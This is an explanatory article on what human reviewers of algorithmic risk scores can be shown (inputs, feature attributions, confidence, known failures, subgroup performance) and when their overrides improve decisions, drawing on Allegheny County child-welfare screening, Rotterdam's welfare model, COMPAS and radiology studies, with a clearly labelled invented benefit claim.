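# What Reviewers Can See Behind an Algorithm's Output: Inputs, Features, Uncertainty and Known Failures

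## What can a reviewer be shown besides the score?

Algorithmic risk scoring uses a statistical model to estimate from records how likely a case is to end badly, for example in a benefit overpayment, a new offence or a child's removal from home. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova wrote in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that criminal justice, education, health care and public services have taken up such tools, often to aid an expert who still makes the decision. That expert is the reviewer, such as a judge, a benefits officer or a call worker on a child-protection hotline, who must accept, change or reject the algorithm's output in a single case.

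In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) proposed four conditions under which a reviewer can reduce risk. She needs causal power (the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it), self-control, fitting intentions and "epistemic access", which they define as sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. Her knowledge can be imperfect as long as she can see that something is wrong and what would put it right. An officer with the authority to cancel a flag has causal power, but she lacks epistemic access if she has no way to find out that the flag should be cancelled.

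### From records to a flag

A score begins with source records, which are original documents or database entries such as a payroll submission, a tenancy agreement or a caseworker's note. Software takes values from these records. Each value is an input, such as one claimant's income last month, and the variable it fills is a feature. The model combines the inputs into a score for the case, either a number or a risk band. When the score passes a threshold, the system usually flags the case for investigation or review.

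Rotterdam ran a system of this sort on its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analysed it for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The city took past investigations labelled as fraud or no fraud and used a learning algorithm to find patterns in 315 features that separated the two groups. The features included age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of up to nine questions about a person's characteristics that ends in a value, and each new tree corrects for errors left by the earlier ones. The software adds the values and scales the total to a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked everyone by score and investigated an average of about 1,000 people a year from the top 10 per cent.

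Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses software to score calls to its child welfare hotline. In the version that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, two models estimated, for every child on a call, the probability of removal from home and the probability of a further call. The software converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20, according to which twentieth of the ranked cases it fell in, and displayed the highest score. A 20 therefore means that the estimated probability ranked in the top twentieth, not that harm is certain. If the removal score was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave the call uninvestigated.

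### An invented claim

Suppose a man with a part-time job claims an income-related benefit. In March he earned £1,400 and declared it. His employer sent the March payroll file twice, and the benefit office's data feed counted both entries, so the office's system records a March wage of £2,800. The model compares declared earnings with reported earnings and produces a score of 0.82. Because this is above the office's threshold of 0.70, the system flags the claim as a probable overpayment. With the correct wage, the score would have been 0.27. De-Arteaga and colleagues call the number on the screen the shown score and the correctly calculated one the assessed score. They needed the two terms because database queries in Allegheny had, for a time, wrongly returned zeros for some inputs.

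The man and his numbers are made up, but payroll data do go wrong in this way. In Britain, the tax authority, HMRC, collects wage data from employers each payday, and the benefit Universal Credit uses the same data. Tax Adviser's *Real Time Information and benefits* mentions well-publicised problems with duplicate employments in HMRC's systems. Under the Department for Work and Pensions guidance *Real Time Information*, staff check a disputed figure against wage slips or bank statements. If they then use the claimant's evidence, they disregard HMRC's data so that the earnings are not counted twice. An American case this year involved a much larger sum. WSB-TV's *Social Security errors for woman with disability put her in danger* (2026) describes a Union City woman who stood to lose her health cover after officials attributed to her a salary of more than $100,000 from an employer across the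 country. Such errors can occur without a risk model, but any model that takes its inputs from these records will carry them forward.

### Five kinds of information

A reviewer can first be shown the inputs and their source records. An input value can mislead without its record, because two accurate figures may still not be comparable. Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, matched the earnings people had declared against income that employers had reported to the tax office. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting ombudsman, describes debts that arose because the two sources named the employer differently. For example, a customer had declared wages from "Maccas" while the tax record used the company's full name. Until July 2016, a compliance officer investigated the selected discrepancies and could discover that both names referred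 to the same employer by searching the business register or talking to the customer.

A reviewer may also learn which features mattered. An explanation is any account of why the system produced this output. One common form, feature attribution, gives each feature a share of the difference between this score and a baseline. If the baseline in the invented office is the average score, 0.20, the attribution might give 0.55 to the gap between declared and reported earnings and 0.07 to the length of the claim, which together make up the difference between 0.20 and 0.82. These shares apply to one person's score, unlike a general list of the features that weigh most in the model. Rotterdam gave the journalists a general list, which would have been the same for every person in the city.

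Confidence is the system's estimate of the chance that its output in this case is right. It can differ from the score, as Allegheny's ranks show. Confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs given 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Some ratings called "confidence" describe the data instead of the output. For example, the Australian tax office rated the reliability of its income data, and Centrelink used only data in the top three ratings. That kind of rating belongs with the source record.

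A known failure condition is a type of case or setting in which someone has found that the system performs worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example in which one module transcribes what applicants say and another evaluates them. The transcription module makes more errors for certain applicants and in certain technical circumstances. A reviewer who knows this can ignore the evaluation in such cases and make her own judgment of the applicant.

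Subgroup performance means accuracy and error rates measured separately for groups of people, for example by age or ethnicity. It is easy to confuse with the rate at which a system flags each group. Braun and colleagues could test whether women in Rotterdam received higher scores than men, but they had no accuracy data by subgroup, so they could not test whether investigators found fraud more often among women. For COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, they cite the news organisation ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to receive a high-risk label and then not reoffend. An error rate like this bears much more directly than a flagging rate on whether a reviewer should believe a particular label.

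A reviewer can be shown the inputs, feature attributions and confidence for an individual case. She can also be shown the system's known failure conditions and subgroup performance, but she has to work out whether they apply to the claim she is reviewing. Confidence is slightly harder to classify, because each figure applies to one case but its reliability can only be judged over many.

### Where the doubled wage becomes visible

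For the invented claim, the table lists what each kind of access would show a reviewer beyond the score. The figures are also invented.

| Added to the score | What the reviewer sees | Describes | Is the mistake visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82, flagged as a probable overpayment | This case | No |
| Input values | Declared £1,400, reported £2,800 | This case | No, though the exact doubling is a hint |
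| Source records | Two payroll entries of £1,400 from one employer for one payday; a bank statement with a single payment | This case | Yes |
| Features | Earnings gap +0.55, length of claim +0.07 | This case | No, but she knows where to look |
| Confidence | 88 per cent | This case | No |
| Known failure condition | A payroll file sent twice can double a wage | The system | Not alone; it is a reason to open the payroll entries |
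| Subgroup performance | 20 per cent of all flags are wrong, 35 per cent among part-time workers | The system | No |

Several of these additions would make matters worse on their own. To a reviewer, £1,400 declared and £2,800 reported looks like proof of a hidden wage. The attribution is consistent with that reading, and so is the confidence figure, which the system computed from the same £2,800. Even if the system is well calibrated, about twelve in a hundred flags at 88 per cent confidence will be wrong, and she cannot tell that this is one of them.

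Lists of what reviewers need tend to focus on the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks for "confidence, drivers and limits" at the moment of decision. Of these, only limits could help with the doubled wage, and only if someone had already recorded the fault in the feed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act into questions for organisations, and it suggests tools including counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have changed the output. A counterfactual for this claim might be that the score would have been 0.27 if reported earnings had been £1,400. The man did earn £1,400, but the reviewer could not learn that from the counterfactual.

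Time limits how much reviewers can use the records available to them. Allegheny's call workers could open hundreds of data elements on the people involved in a call, and the county introduced its score because nobody could use them all systematically. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports more than 80 screening decisions a day. At that pace, reviewers may open the right entry only if an attribution points to the earnings gap or a warning mentions duplicate payroll files.

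The table would be different for another mistake. If the wage had been correct and the score had been high because the model gave great weight to poor language skills, the payroll entries would have looked correct, but the feature attribution would have revealed the problem.

### The claimant's explanation and the auditor's code

A reviewer may see only a score, such as 0.82, even if the claimant has a right to an explanation or an auditor has access to the code.

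Rotterdam gave the journalists the model file and the source code, and accidentally included the training data in a file of charts. But auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The code would not have helped with the invented claim, because the model does what its designers intended with the number it receives, and an auditor could read every line without finding a fault.

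The affected person's access can be narrow and still matter. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the case of Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin whose judge had consulted a COMPAS score. The court held that he could verify his own answers and the public data on his criminal history. It did not address his inability to examine how much those answers counted, which the developer, Northpointe, kept as a trade secret. That was a serious gap for Loomis, but the same narrow access would be enough for the man with the doubled wage. He would see "March: £2,800" and know at once that it was wrong. The reviewer has never seen his payslip and would not know, so his knowledge helps her only if it reaches her before she decides.

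Centrelink's 2016 online system showed customers the tax-office figures and let them correct errors, but it largely removed the reviewer. A compliance officer stepped in only when the system did not accept a customer's evidence. In Allegheny, the call workers who reviewed the scores had the records, but the county concedes in its own summary of research that they did not know which data went into the score or how the model weighted that data.

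### Overrides and over-reliance

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's output. If the reviewer closes the invented claim without action, she overrides the flag, and because the flag was wrong, this is a corrective override. It would still be corrective if she had closed the claim out of sympathy and never opened the payroll entries, since the term describes the result rather than her reasons. Closing another claim, whose claimant really had hidden a second wage, would be a detrimental override. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) sorts all the possibilities into four types: correct adherence, detrimental adherence, corrective overriding and detrimental overriding. Whether a reviewer's overrides improve decisions on balance depends partly on how often the system is wrong.

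Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output that the reviewer could have rejected. The reviewer of the invented claim over-relies if she upholds the flag and the office demands money back. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, so an officer who distrusts the system but upholds its wrong flag to save time also over-relies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, under-reliance.

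*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition of over-reliance, counting only cases where a person was right at first and then switched to the system's wrong answer. Under this definition, a reviewer who read the file, correctly found the claim in order and then changed her mind after seeing the score of 0.82 has over-relied. A reviewer who saw the flag before forming a judgement is not counted, so rates from studies with different definitions are not directly comparable. Neither definition distinguishes a reviewer who had both payroll entries on her screen and overlooked them from one who was shown only a number. A reminder to check the pay dates might help the first reviewer, but the second would have no payroll entries to check.

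## When does more information lead to better overrides?

A reviewer who accepts every output is exactly as accurate as the tool. Once she starts to override, she corrects some wrong outputs and spoils some right ones. Let *a* be the probability that an output is right, *r* the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that she wrongly overturns. For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy of the final decisions is

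*a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *af*

Suppose a tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *r* of its errors but wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs. Her corrections add (1 − *a*)*r* to the tool's accuracy and her mistakes subtract *af*, so review improves accuracy only if *r*/*f* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*).

In the invented benefit office, 200 of every 1,000 flags are wrong, so *a* is 0.80. A reviewer who closed 10 per cent of the 1,000 flags at random would close 20 wrong ones and 80 right ones, and accuracy would fall to 74 per cent. If she closed 60 per cent of the wrong flags and only 5 per cent of the right ones, she would correct 120 errors and introduce 40, and accuracy would rise to 88 per cent.

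The ratio she needs rises quickly as tools improve, from 4 when the tool is right 80 per cent of the time to 19 when it is right 95 per cent of the time. The reviewer who added eight percentage points has a ratio of 12. Given 1,000 outputs from the better tool, she would correct 30 and spoil about 48. Accuracy would drop from 95 to about 93 per cent, even though she is as skilled as before, because she has fewer errors to find and more right outputs to spoil.

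Information helps if it separates wrong outputs from right ones well enough. Suppose the reviewer closes a flag whenever she notices a clue, such as a reported wage exactly twice the declared one. If 60 per cent of wrong flags and 5 per cent of right flags have the clue, her accuracy is the 88 per cent given above. If 20 per cent of right flags have it instead, her accuracy falls to 76 per cent, although the clue is still three times as common among wrong flags.

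Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are correct, and the override rate does not measure this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans in a hospital system that was introducing an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Radiologists at first rejected 30 per cent of the tool's positive findings, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. The decline could mean that they had learned which findings to trust, or that they had stopped checking.

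It also shows that *r* and *f* can change with use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. A ratio measured in a one-hour experiment may not hold after a reviewer has used the algorithm for a year.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

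Accuracy treats both mistakes as equally bad. In the benefit office, closing a correct flag loses the office some money, while upholding a wrong one can leave a claimant with a debt he does not owe. Suppose the office considers the second mistake four times as bad. If *q* is the probability that a flag is wrong, upholding it has an expected harm of 4*q* and closing it an expected harm of 1 − *q*. The reviewer should therefore close the flag once *q* exceeds 20 per cent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, she would wait until *q* exceeded 50 per cent.

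In child protection, by contrast, leaving a child in danger may be worse than making a needless visit. If it is nine times as bad, a call worker should override a high-risk score only when she is more than 90 per cent sure that it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use an example in which the two errors are closer in severity. If getting caught in the rain without an umbrella counts as a loss of 100 and carrying one on a dry day as a loss of 50, it is worth taking the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one third.

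Costs also change the required *r*/*f*, which becomes *a*/(1 − *a*) multiplied by the cost of a wrong override and divided by the cost of a wrong acceptance. For the benefit office this is 4 × 1/4, or 1, so random overrides break even and any reviewer who does better than chance is useful. The office's subgroup figures are now a reason to override, though they were not when costs were equal. Among part-time workers, 35 per cent of flags are wrong, which is above the 20 per cent threshold, so closing all the flags on this group unread would reduce the total cost. It would also let 65 real overpayments go for every 100 flags closed. An office in that position should probably reconsider when it flags part-time workers, instead of leaving reviewers to close the flags one at a time.

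In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) use the same rule to model radiologists, who recommend treatment when the odds of disease exceed the weight they give a false alarm divided by the weight they give a missed case. This ratio can differ between radiologists, so two reviewers can have the same information, agree on the probabilities and still disagree about an override.

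### Three kinds of tool error

A tool can be wrong because an input is wrong, as with the doubled wage or the zeros that Allegheny's database queries returned.

An algorithm's output can also be wrong because the model never had a relevant fact. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opaque patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is the likely cause if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if not. The cough is recorded in the patient's notes, which the image model does not use.

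Finally, the inputs may be correct and sufficient but the model may be wrong for this kind of case, perhaps because its training data contained few like it. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish information asymmetry, where person and model have different facts, from capability asymmetry, where they process the same facts differently.

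| What the reviewer can see | Wrong input | Fact the model never had | Model wrong for this kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and source records | Yes, if she compares the two | Only if the file contains more than the model used | No, the records are correct |
| Feature attribution | No, but it may show which input to check | No, a missing feature has no share | Sometimes, if a feature has an implausible share |
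| Confidence | No | No, though a low figure may reflect the gap | Only if the figure is low for such cases |
| Known failure condition | No, but it can prompt a check | No, but it can prompt a question | Yes, if she recognises the case |
| Subgroup performance | No | No | Partly, since it casts doubt on a group of outputs |

The five kinds of information help least when the model lacks a relevant fact, because nearly all of them describe the model or the data it used. The reviewer has to get the fact from somewhere else, such as a phone call, an interview or a medical note. A list of the model's inputs can at least help her notice that the fact is missing.

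Some facts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, are unknown to everyone when the decision is due. Guo and colleagues object to studies that score decisions against later outcomes without accounting for how well anyone could have done with the information available at the time. If some errors can't be detected when the decision is made, no screen can raise *r* to 1.

### Facts that only the reviewer has

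Hemmer and colleagues tested how much one extra piece of information helps people who review a model's predictions. They trained a model to predict house prices from the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. They recruited 120 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each participant estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then after seeing the model's prediction. About half also saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not use. Because price estimates are not simply right or wrong, the researchers measured the average error in dollars.

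| | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with the model's prediction | $160,095 | $148,009 |

With the photograph, people improved on the model by about $15,000, although their own guesses had been about $37,000 worse than the model's. The gain was not statistically significant without the photograph. A reviewer can therefore improve on a tool that is more accurate than she is, provided she does well on cases where it does badly. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when a model's errors are negatively correlated with a person's, the person can follow strategies that guarantee an improvement.

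On houses where their own guess was better than the model's, people still achieved only 45 per cent of the possible improvement with the photograph and 34 per cent without it.

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people do better when told on screen which facts a model lacks. The 664 participants saw eight features of each house and a price from a model that used only five of them. The model lacked the rating of material and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. One group was not told about the missing features, another was told at the start, and a third was told at the start and also had the missing features highlighted for every house. All participants practised on 12 houses with feedback, then priced 12 more without it.

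Averaged over all groups, people came $17,841 closer to the true price than the model did. Their advantage was $17,466 with no notice, $15,560 with the initial notice and $20,226 with constant highlighting, but neither kind of notice significantly improved accuracy. Among people with less experience of browsing homes, the initial notice alone increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suggest that participants may not have needed the notices, since they had only eight features to look at and had received feedback. Eighty per cent mentioned using at least one of the missing features. A reviewer with a long case file and no feedback might benefit more, though the experiment does not show this.

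The missing features also differed greatly in how much they improved the model. Adding the rating of material and finish raised its accuracy by 6.23 per cent, and adding bathrooms raised it by a further 4.64 per cent. Heating added only 0.80 per cent, because the other features already provided most of the same information. A list that only named the missing features would give heating the same prominence as the rating.

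Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital system. Each radiologist worked with varying information: the X-ray alone, or the X-ray with an AI prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI model used only the X-ray, and the researchers told the radiologists so. For each medical condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether to treat or follow up. The researchers compared these answers with the averaged judgement of five chest specialists.

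Clinical history reduced the average deviation from the specialists by 4.0 per cent, a modest gain of roughly 0.01 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. The specialists had also read the history, so part of the gain may come from this shared information, but the result held under several other definitions of the correct answer.

### Another view of the same inputs

The AI predictions in the same experiment did not improve diagnoses on average, even though the model was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Access to the predictions reduced the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the model's by 18.3 per cent, so the radiologists had not ignored them. The predictions improved diagnoses when the model was confident that a condition was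 absent, and worsened them when the model was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 per cent chance of disease, or odds of one to four. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four and brings the chance to 50 per cent. The model's prediction, based on the same shadow, also puts the odds at four times the usual level. If she multiplies her odds by four again, she counts the shadow twice and reaches 80 per cent.

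*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that someone who optimally combined the AI's information with her own could never do worse with AI than without it, though she would gain less the more the two overlapped. Real radiologists did not combine them optimally, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the model alone.

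An attribution, a confidence figure or a second score that software computes from a case's inputs contains no new fact about the case. An ideal reviewer who knew the inputs and the model could conclude just as much without it, unless it led her to discover that an input was wrong. Known failure conditions and subgroup performance can add information because they come from the outcomes of other cases.

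Guo and colleagues measure the value of new information in a way that accounts for its overlap with the decisions people already make. They take the best result anyone could achieve using both the information and those decisions, and subtract the best result achievable from the decisions alone. In the invented office, a reviewer who upholds every flag is right 80 per cent of the time. Using the clue that appears in 60 per cent of wrong flags and 5 per cent of right ones can raise that by eight percentage points. The weaker clue, which appears in 20 per cent of right flags, adds nothing when the two kinds of error are equally serious, because the reviewer does best by ignoring it.

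Real reviewers may overlook information that an ideal reviewer would use, so presenting the same data in a new way can still help. Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people and another house-price task. They labeled two of the six features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so participants couldn't interpret them. One model used all six features, the other used only the four readable ones, and both were about equally accurate. The six-feature model, which used information participants lacked, helped slightly more, reducing their error by 6.24 percentage points compared with 5.96 for the four-feature model.

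With that model, a standard feature attribution was no better than no explanation, with reductions of 5.88 and 5.96 points respectively. The reduction rose to 6.94 points when the screen also highlighted the features through which the model added the most information beyond what people's own guesses already reflected. The researchers had built the gap in knowledge into the task, so the result is a proof of concept. To copy the method, an office would need records of reviewers' unaided judgements and of the correct answers.

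The limit applies to what software derives from the inputs, and people can still add accuracy by reading the inputs themselves. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compares radiologists who saw only the X-ray with models that used the same image, and offers a method for finding groups of cases where human judgement is likely to help. In a second experiment, Hemmer and colleagues had 144 people classify distorted photographs with one of two models. In both groups, the person and the model had the same photograph. Both models were wrong on 26.7 per cent of the images, but the researchers had trained one to do better on images that people found difficult. People working with that model were wrong 14.6 per cent of the time, compared with 24.7 per cent for people working with the ordinary model.

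## Can reviewers catch a score computed from wrong data?

A reviewer can catch a score computed from wrong data if she has a correct record and checks the score against it before she decides. Call workers in Allegheny County investigated many children whose scores a database fault had lowered, although none of the workers knew about the fault. Elsewhere, reviewers had access to a wrong input but did not correct it, or an agency sent out accusations before any official had looked at the case.

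### How a wrong value gets into a score

Suppose a child-protection hotline receives a call about a boy whose family has been the subject of four earlier calls. When the worker submits her report, the software queries the county's database for the number of earlier calls that name him. If the query fails, the software should record the number as unknown. If it records 0 instead, the model treats the boy as having no history, which lowers his score.

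Other faults can occur without a software failure. The database may still list the boy's mother as being in drug treatment because the clinic last sent a file two years ago. A clerk may tick "yes" on a form where the answer was "no". A matching program may merge the files of two boys with the same name and birthday, so the other boy's history appears in this boy's file.

A person's role can also change after the software has run. Suppose the first caller says on Monday that the stepfather hurt the boy, so the model counts the stepfather's criminal record. On Wednesday, the worker learns that it was an uncle. The original input matched what the county believed on Monday, but recalculating on Wednesday would give a different score.

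To catch these faults, the reviewer needs the value the software used, the record it came from and that record's date. The date would show that the clinic file is old, but it would not reveal the joined files, because a clerk may have updated them this morning.

| Fault | What would reveal it | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Query returns 0 | The 0 beside the four earlier call reports | A repaired query and new scores for every family affected |
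| Stale record | The date of the clinic's file | A current file from the clinic |
| Mistyped answer | The entry beside the original form | A corrected entry |
| Two people's files joined | The full list of entries, with addresses or identity numbers | Separate files, in every database that copied the joined one |
| Role changes later | The role each adult had when the software ran | A new calculation with the current roles |

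Correcting a record does not automatically correct the score. If the program calculates a score once and stores it, the old number stays on the screen until someone runs the calculation again. If the reviewer changes only the program's copy of the value, the next run will fetch the wrong value from the source.

A long form is likely to contain at least one mistake. If staff enter one answer in a hundred wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, about 63 per cent of forms with 100 answers will contain an error. Most of those errors may hardly change the score, but a reviewer can't tell which ones change it significantly unless she knows how the model weights the answers or can recalculate the score.

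### The fault in Allegheny's queries

Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) dates the first use of its screening tool to August 2016. One of two problems with the scores was that the tool displayed a 0 for newborns during the first four months. The scale starts at 1, so a 0 is easy to recognise as a failure, and the county fixed the problem by the end of November.

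The other fault was harder to see. Database queries wrongly returned zeros for counts and yes-or-no indicators, but the resulting scores looked ordinary. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, date the repair to 1 February 2019. Until then, the call workers, whom the county calls screeners, did not know anything was wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to study how screeners respond to wrong scores. They examined 11,802 referrals (calls about one or more children) from August 2016 to December 2017, and had both the shown score and the assessed, or corrected, score for each. They left out calls the county had to investigate by law and calls about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice in those.

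Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to leave a referral uninvestigated if the tool showed it as mandatory. They investigated 66 per cent of the referrals shown as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those that the tool wrongly showed as mandatory.

The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among referrals with a shown score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose assessed score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Among referrals that should have been mandatory, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score the screener saw, even when the shown removal score was more than 12 points too low.

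After an investigation, the county decides whether to offer the family services, and these decisions are a partial check on whether the screeners were right. Among investigated families whose displayed scores fell in the same band, the county offered services to more than half of those with underestimated scores but to only 15 per cent of the rest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to records was a key reason. Screeners could still open the administrative data system, which had the correct child-welfare history even when the tool had used a zero. They also had the information from the call. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, a screener usually takes the call, can look up everyone involved, enters the information and only then receives the score. The whole process takes 25 to 35 minutes on average. A screener who has read about four earlier calls may therefore decide to investigate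 without working out why the score is low.

The tool did not display its inputs or explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs could have had either of two effects. In the invented case, a screener who had just read four call reports might have noticed the line "earlier calls: 0" and reported the fault. Another screener might have trusted the line as a summary of the file and never opened the reports. All the screeners had the same display, so we cannot tell from the data which effect would have been stronger.

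The display can also hide an error in the score. The American Civil Liberties Union's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* describes a version of the tool that replaced some numbers with labels. If the highest score on a call was below 11 and no child was under seven, the screener saw only "Low Risk Protocol". If a faulty query had changed that score from 10 to 3, the screener would have seen the same label.

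### What the follow-up studies add

In a later version of their paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova analysed 10,946 referrals made after the tool was introduced. According to their appendix, the score shown was too low in 5,836 referrals, too high in 2,652 and correct in 2,458. Most errors were small, and some came from changes in adults' roles after the first calculation rather than from the faulty queries.

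The mandatory label was missing from 1,958 referrals that should have had it, about two-thirds of all that qualified, and was applied by mistake to only 41. If the 57 per cent in the first paper is based on a similar number of mistaken labels, its margin of error is about plus or minus 15 percentage points. The true rate could then be as high as the 66 per cent for all labelled referrals, so this comparison is weak evidence that screeners resisted mistaken labels.

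The much larger number of underestimated scores poses a different problem. The errors were not random, and Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the error in a score from other facts about the case. A query can wrongly return zero only for a family that has something to count, so families with underestimated scores probably had longer histories than other families with the same displayed score. Even a screener who ignored the tool would have investigated them more often.

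The later paper therefore compares referrals with the same assessed score and accounts for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds that screeners investigated were about 1.7 times as high when the shown score was too low. Once investigated, these families had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened. They seem to have been at higher risk than even the corrected score indicated, and the screeners' decisions reflected this.

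Screeners, however, seemed more likely to investigate the 41 referrals with mistaken labels than similar ones without the label, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Because there were so few cases, Fogliato and colleagues treat this only as a hint of over-reliance. Over-reliance is plausible because the label also made it more trouble to leave a call uninvestigated.

Cheng and Chouldechova studied 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. Among referrals with the same displayed score, screeners investigated those whose score was too low 27 percentage points more often than those scored correctly. The gap shrank to 12 points after the researchers adjusted for the month, the supervisor and details such as the children's ages and the allegations. More than half of the original gap therefore reflected differences between the cases, which someone could see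 without knowing about the fault.

Scores that were too high had much less effect on decisions. Screeners investigated referrals with these scores about 4 percentage points less often than correctly scored ones, and among referrals without the mandatory label the difference was not statistically significant. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that overestimates may be harder to spot, or that staff would rather investigate needlessly than leave a child in danger.

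The study also tested whether, as De-Arteaga and colleagues had wondered in the first paper, screeners coped because many had learned the job before the tool existed. If so, screeners hired later should have done worse. But among referrals without the mandatory label, underestimation raised the investigation rate by 14 points for the experienced group and 15 for the newer one, which is no real difference. Both groups had access to records and calls.

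Wrong inputs can also make reviewers look biased in an audit. At the same shown score, screeners investigated referrals about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than referrals about white children, but white children's scores were more often too high. When Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the direction of the error, the difference fell to 0.2 percentage points.

None of these studies can show which part of the screeners' work made the difference. No one randomly gave only some screeners access to the records, and the data show what screeners decided but not which files they opened or what callers told them. Service outcomes exist only for families the county investigated, so they reveal little about the calls that screeners dismissed. Cheng and Chouldechova do not judge whether the decisions were good, because they had no reliable record of which children had been maltreated.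 The studies do rule out blind obedience to the score, and they make access to records a likely explanation for the difference.

### Wrong inputs within a reviewer's reach

Maryland's sentencing worksheets gave judges more to check than a number alone. A worksheet assigns points for the offence and the offender's record, and the points lead to a recommended sentence. In 2012, Bushway, Owens and Piehl used mistakes people had made when filling in the worksheets to study judges' decisions. As De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise the results, judges discounted recommendations that were too high but tended to follow those that were too low for violent offences.

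A judge who had the worksheet could redo the sum, and one who also had the criminal record could check the points. Low recommendations still influenced sentences. This is the reverse of the pattern in Allegheny, where screeners largely made up for low scores but were less successful with high ones. Perhaps people find one kind of error easier to detect. But the same pattern would arise if judges leaned towards leniency and screeners towards investigation, and neither group detected many errors.

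*Code of silence* (Wexler, 2017) describes how Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a mistake in his own COMPAS assessment. He had gone to prison for his part in an armed robbery at 16 in which an employee died. Twenty-six years later, he had an excellent record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. After the parole board turned him down, he discovered that the assessment wrongly said he had notable disciplinary problems.

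Prison staff had Rodríguez's assessment and his disciplinary file, so they could have compared the two. The board had the score and could consult his prison record. Rodríguez could see the answers on the assessment, but the company kept the weights secret from him, as it did from the defendant in *State v. Loomis*. So he could show that an input was wrong but not how much it had raised the score, and he could not get anyone to correct it. He went back to the board with the same score, and this time it released him.

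According to *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, the first denial rested on the erroneous score. But a correct score might not have freed him. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 New York hearings that ended in denial and found that 85 per cent of the prisoners had low COMPAS scores for violence and arrest. The sample was not representative and contained only denials, so it can't show how much a low score helps, but it does show that the board often denies parole to people with low scores.

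An outsider is much less likely to find such a mistake. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and staff enter the answers into the software. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue that errors in secret tools easily go unnoticed. They point to defendants in the Broward data who had long criminal histories but low scores. A wrong answer could explain such a score, but so could a correct answer to another question. The researchers could not tell which, because they had neither the full questionnaires nor the formula.

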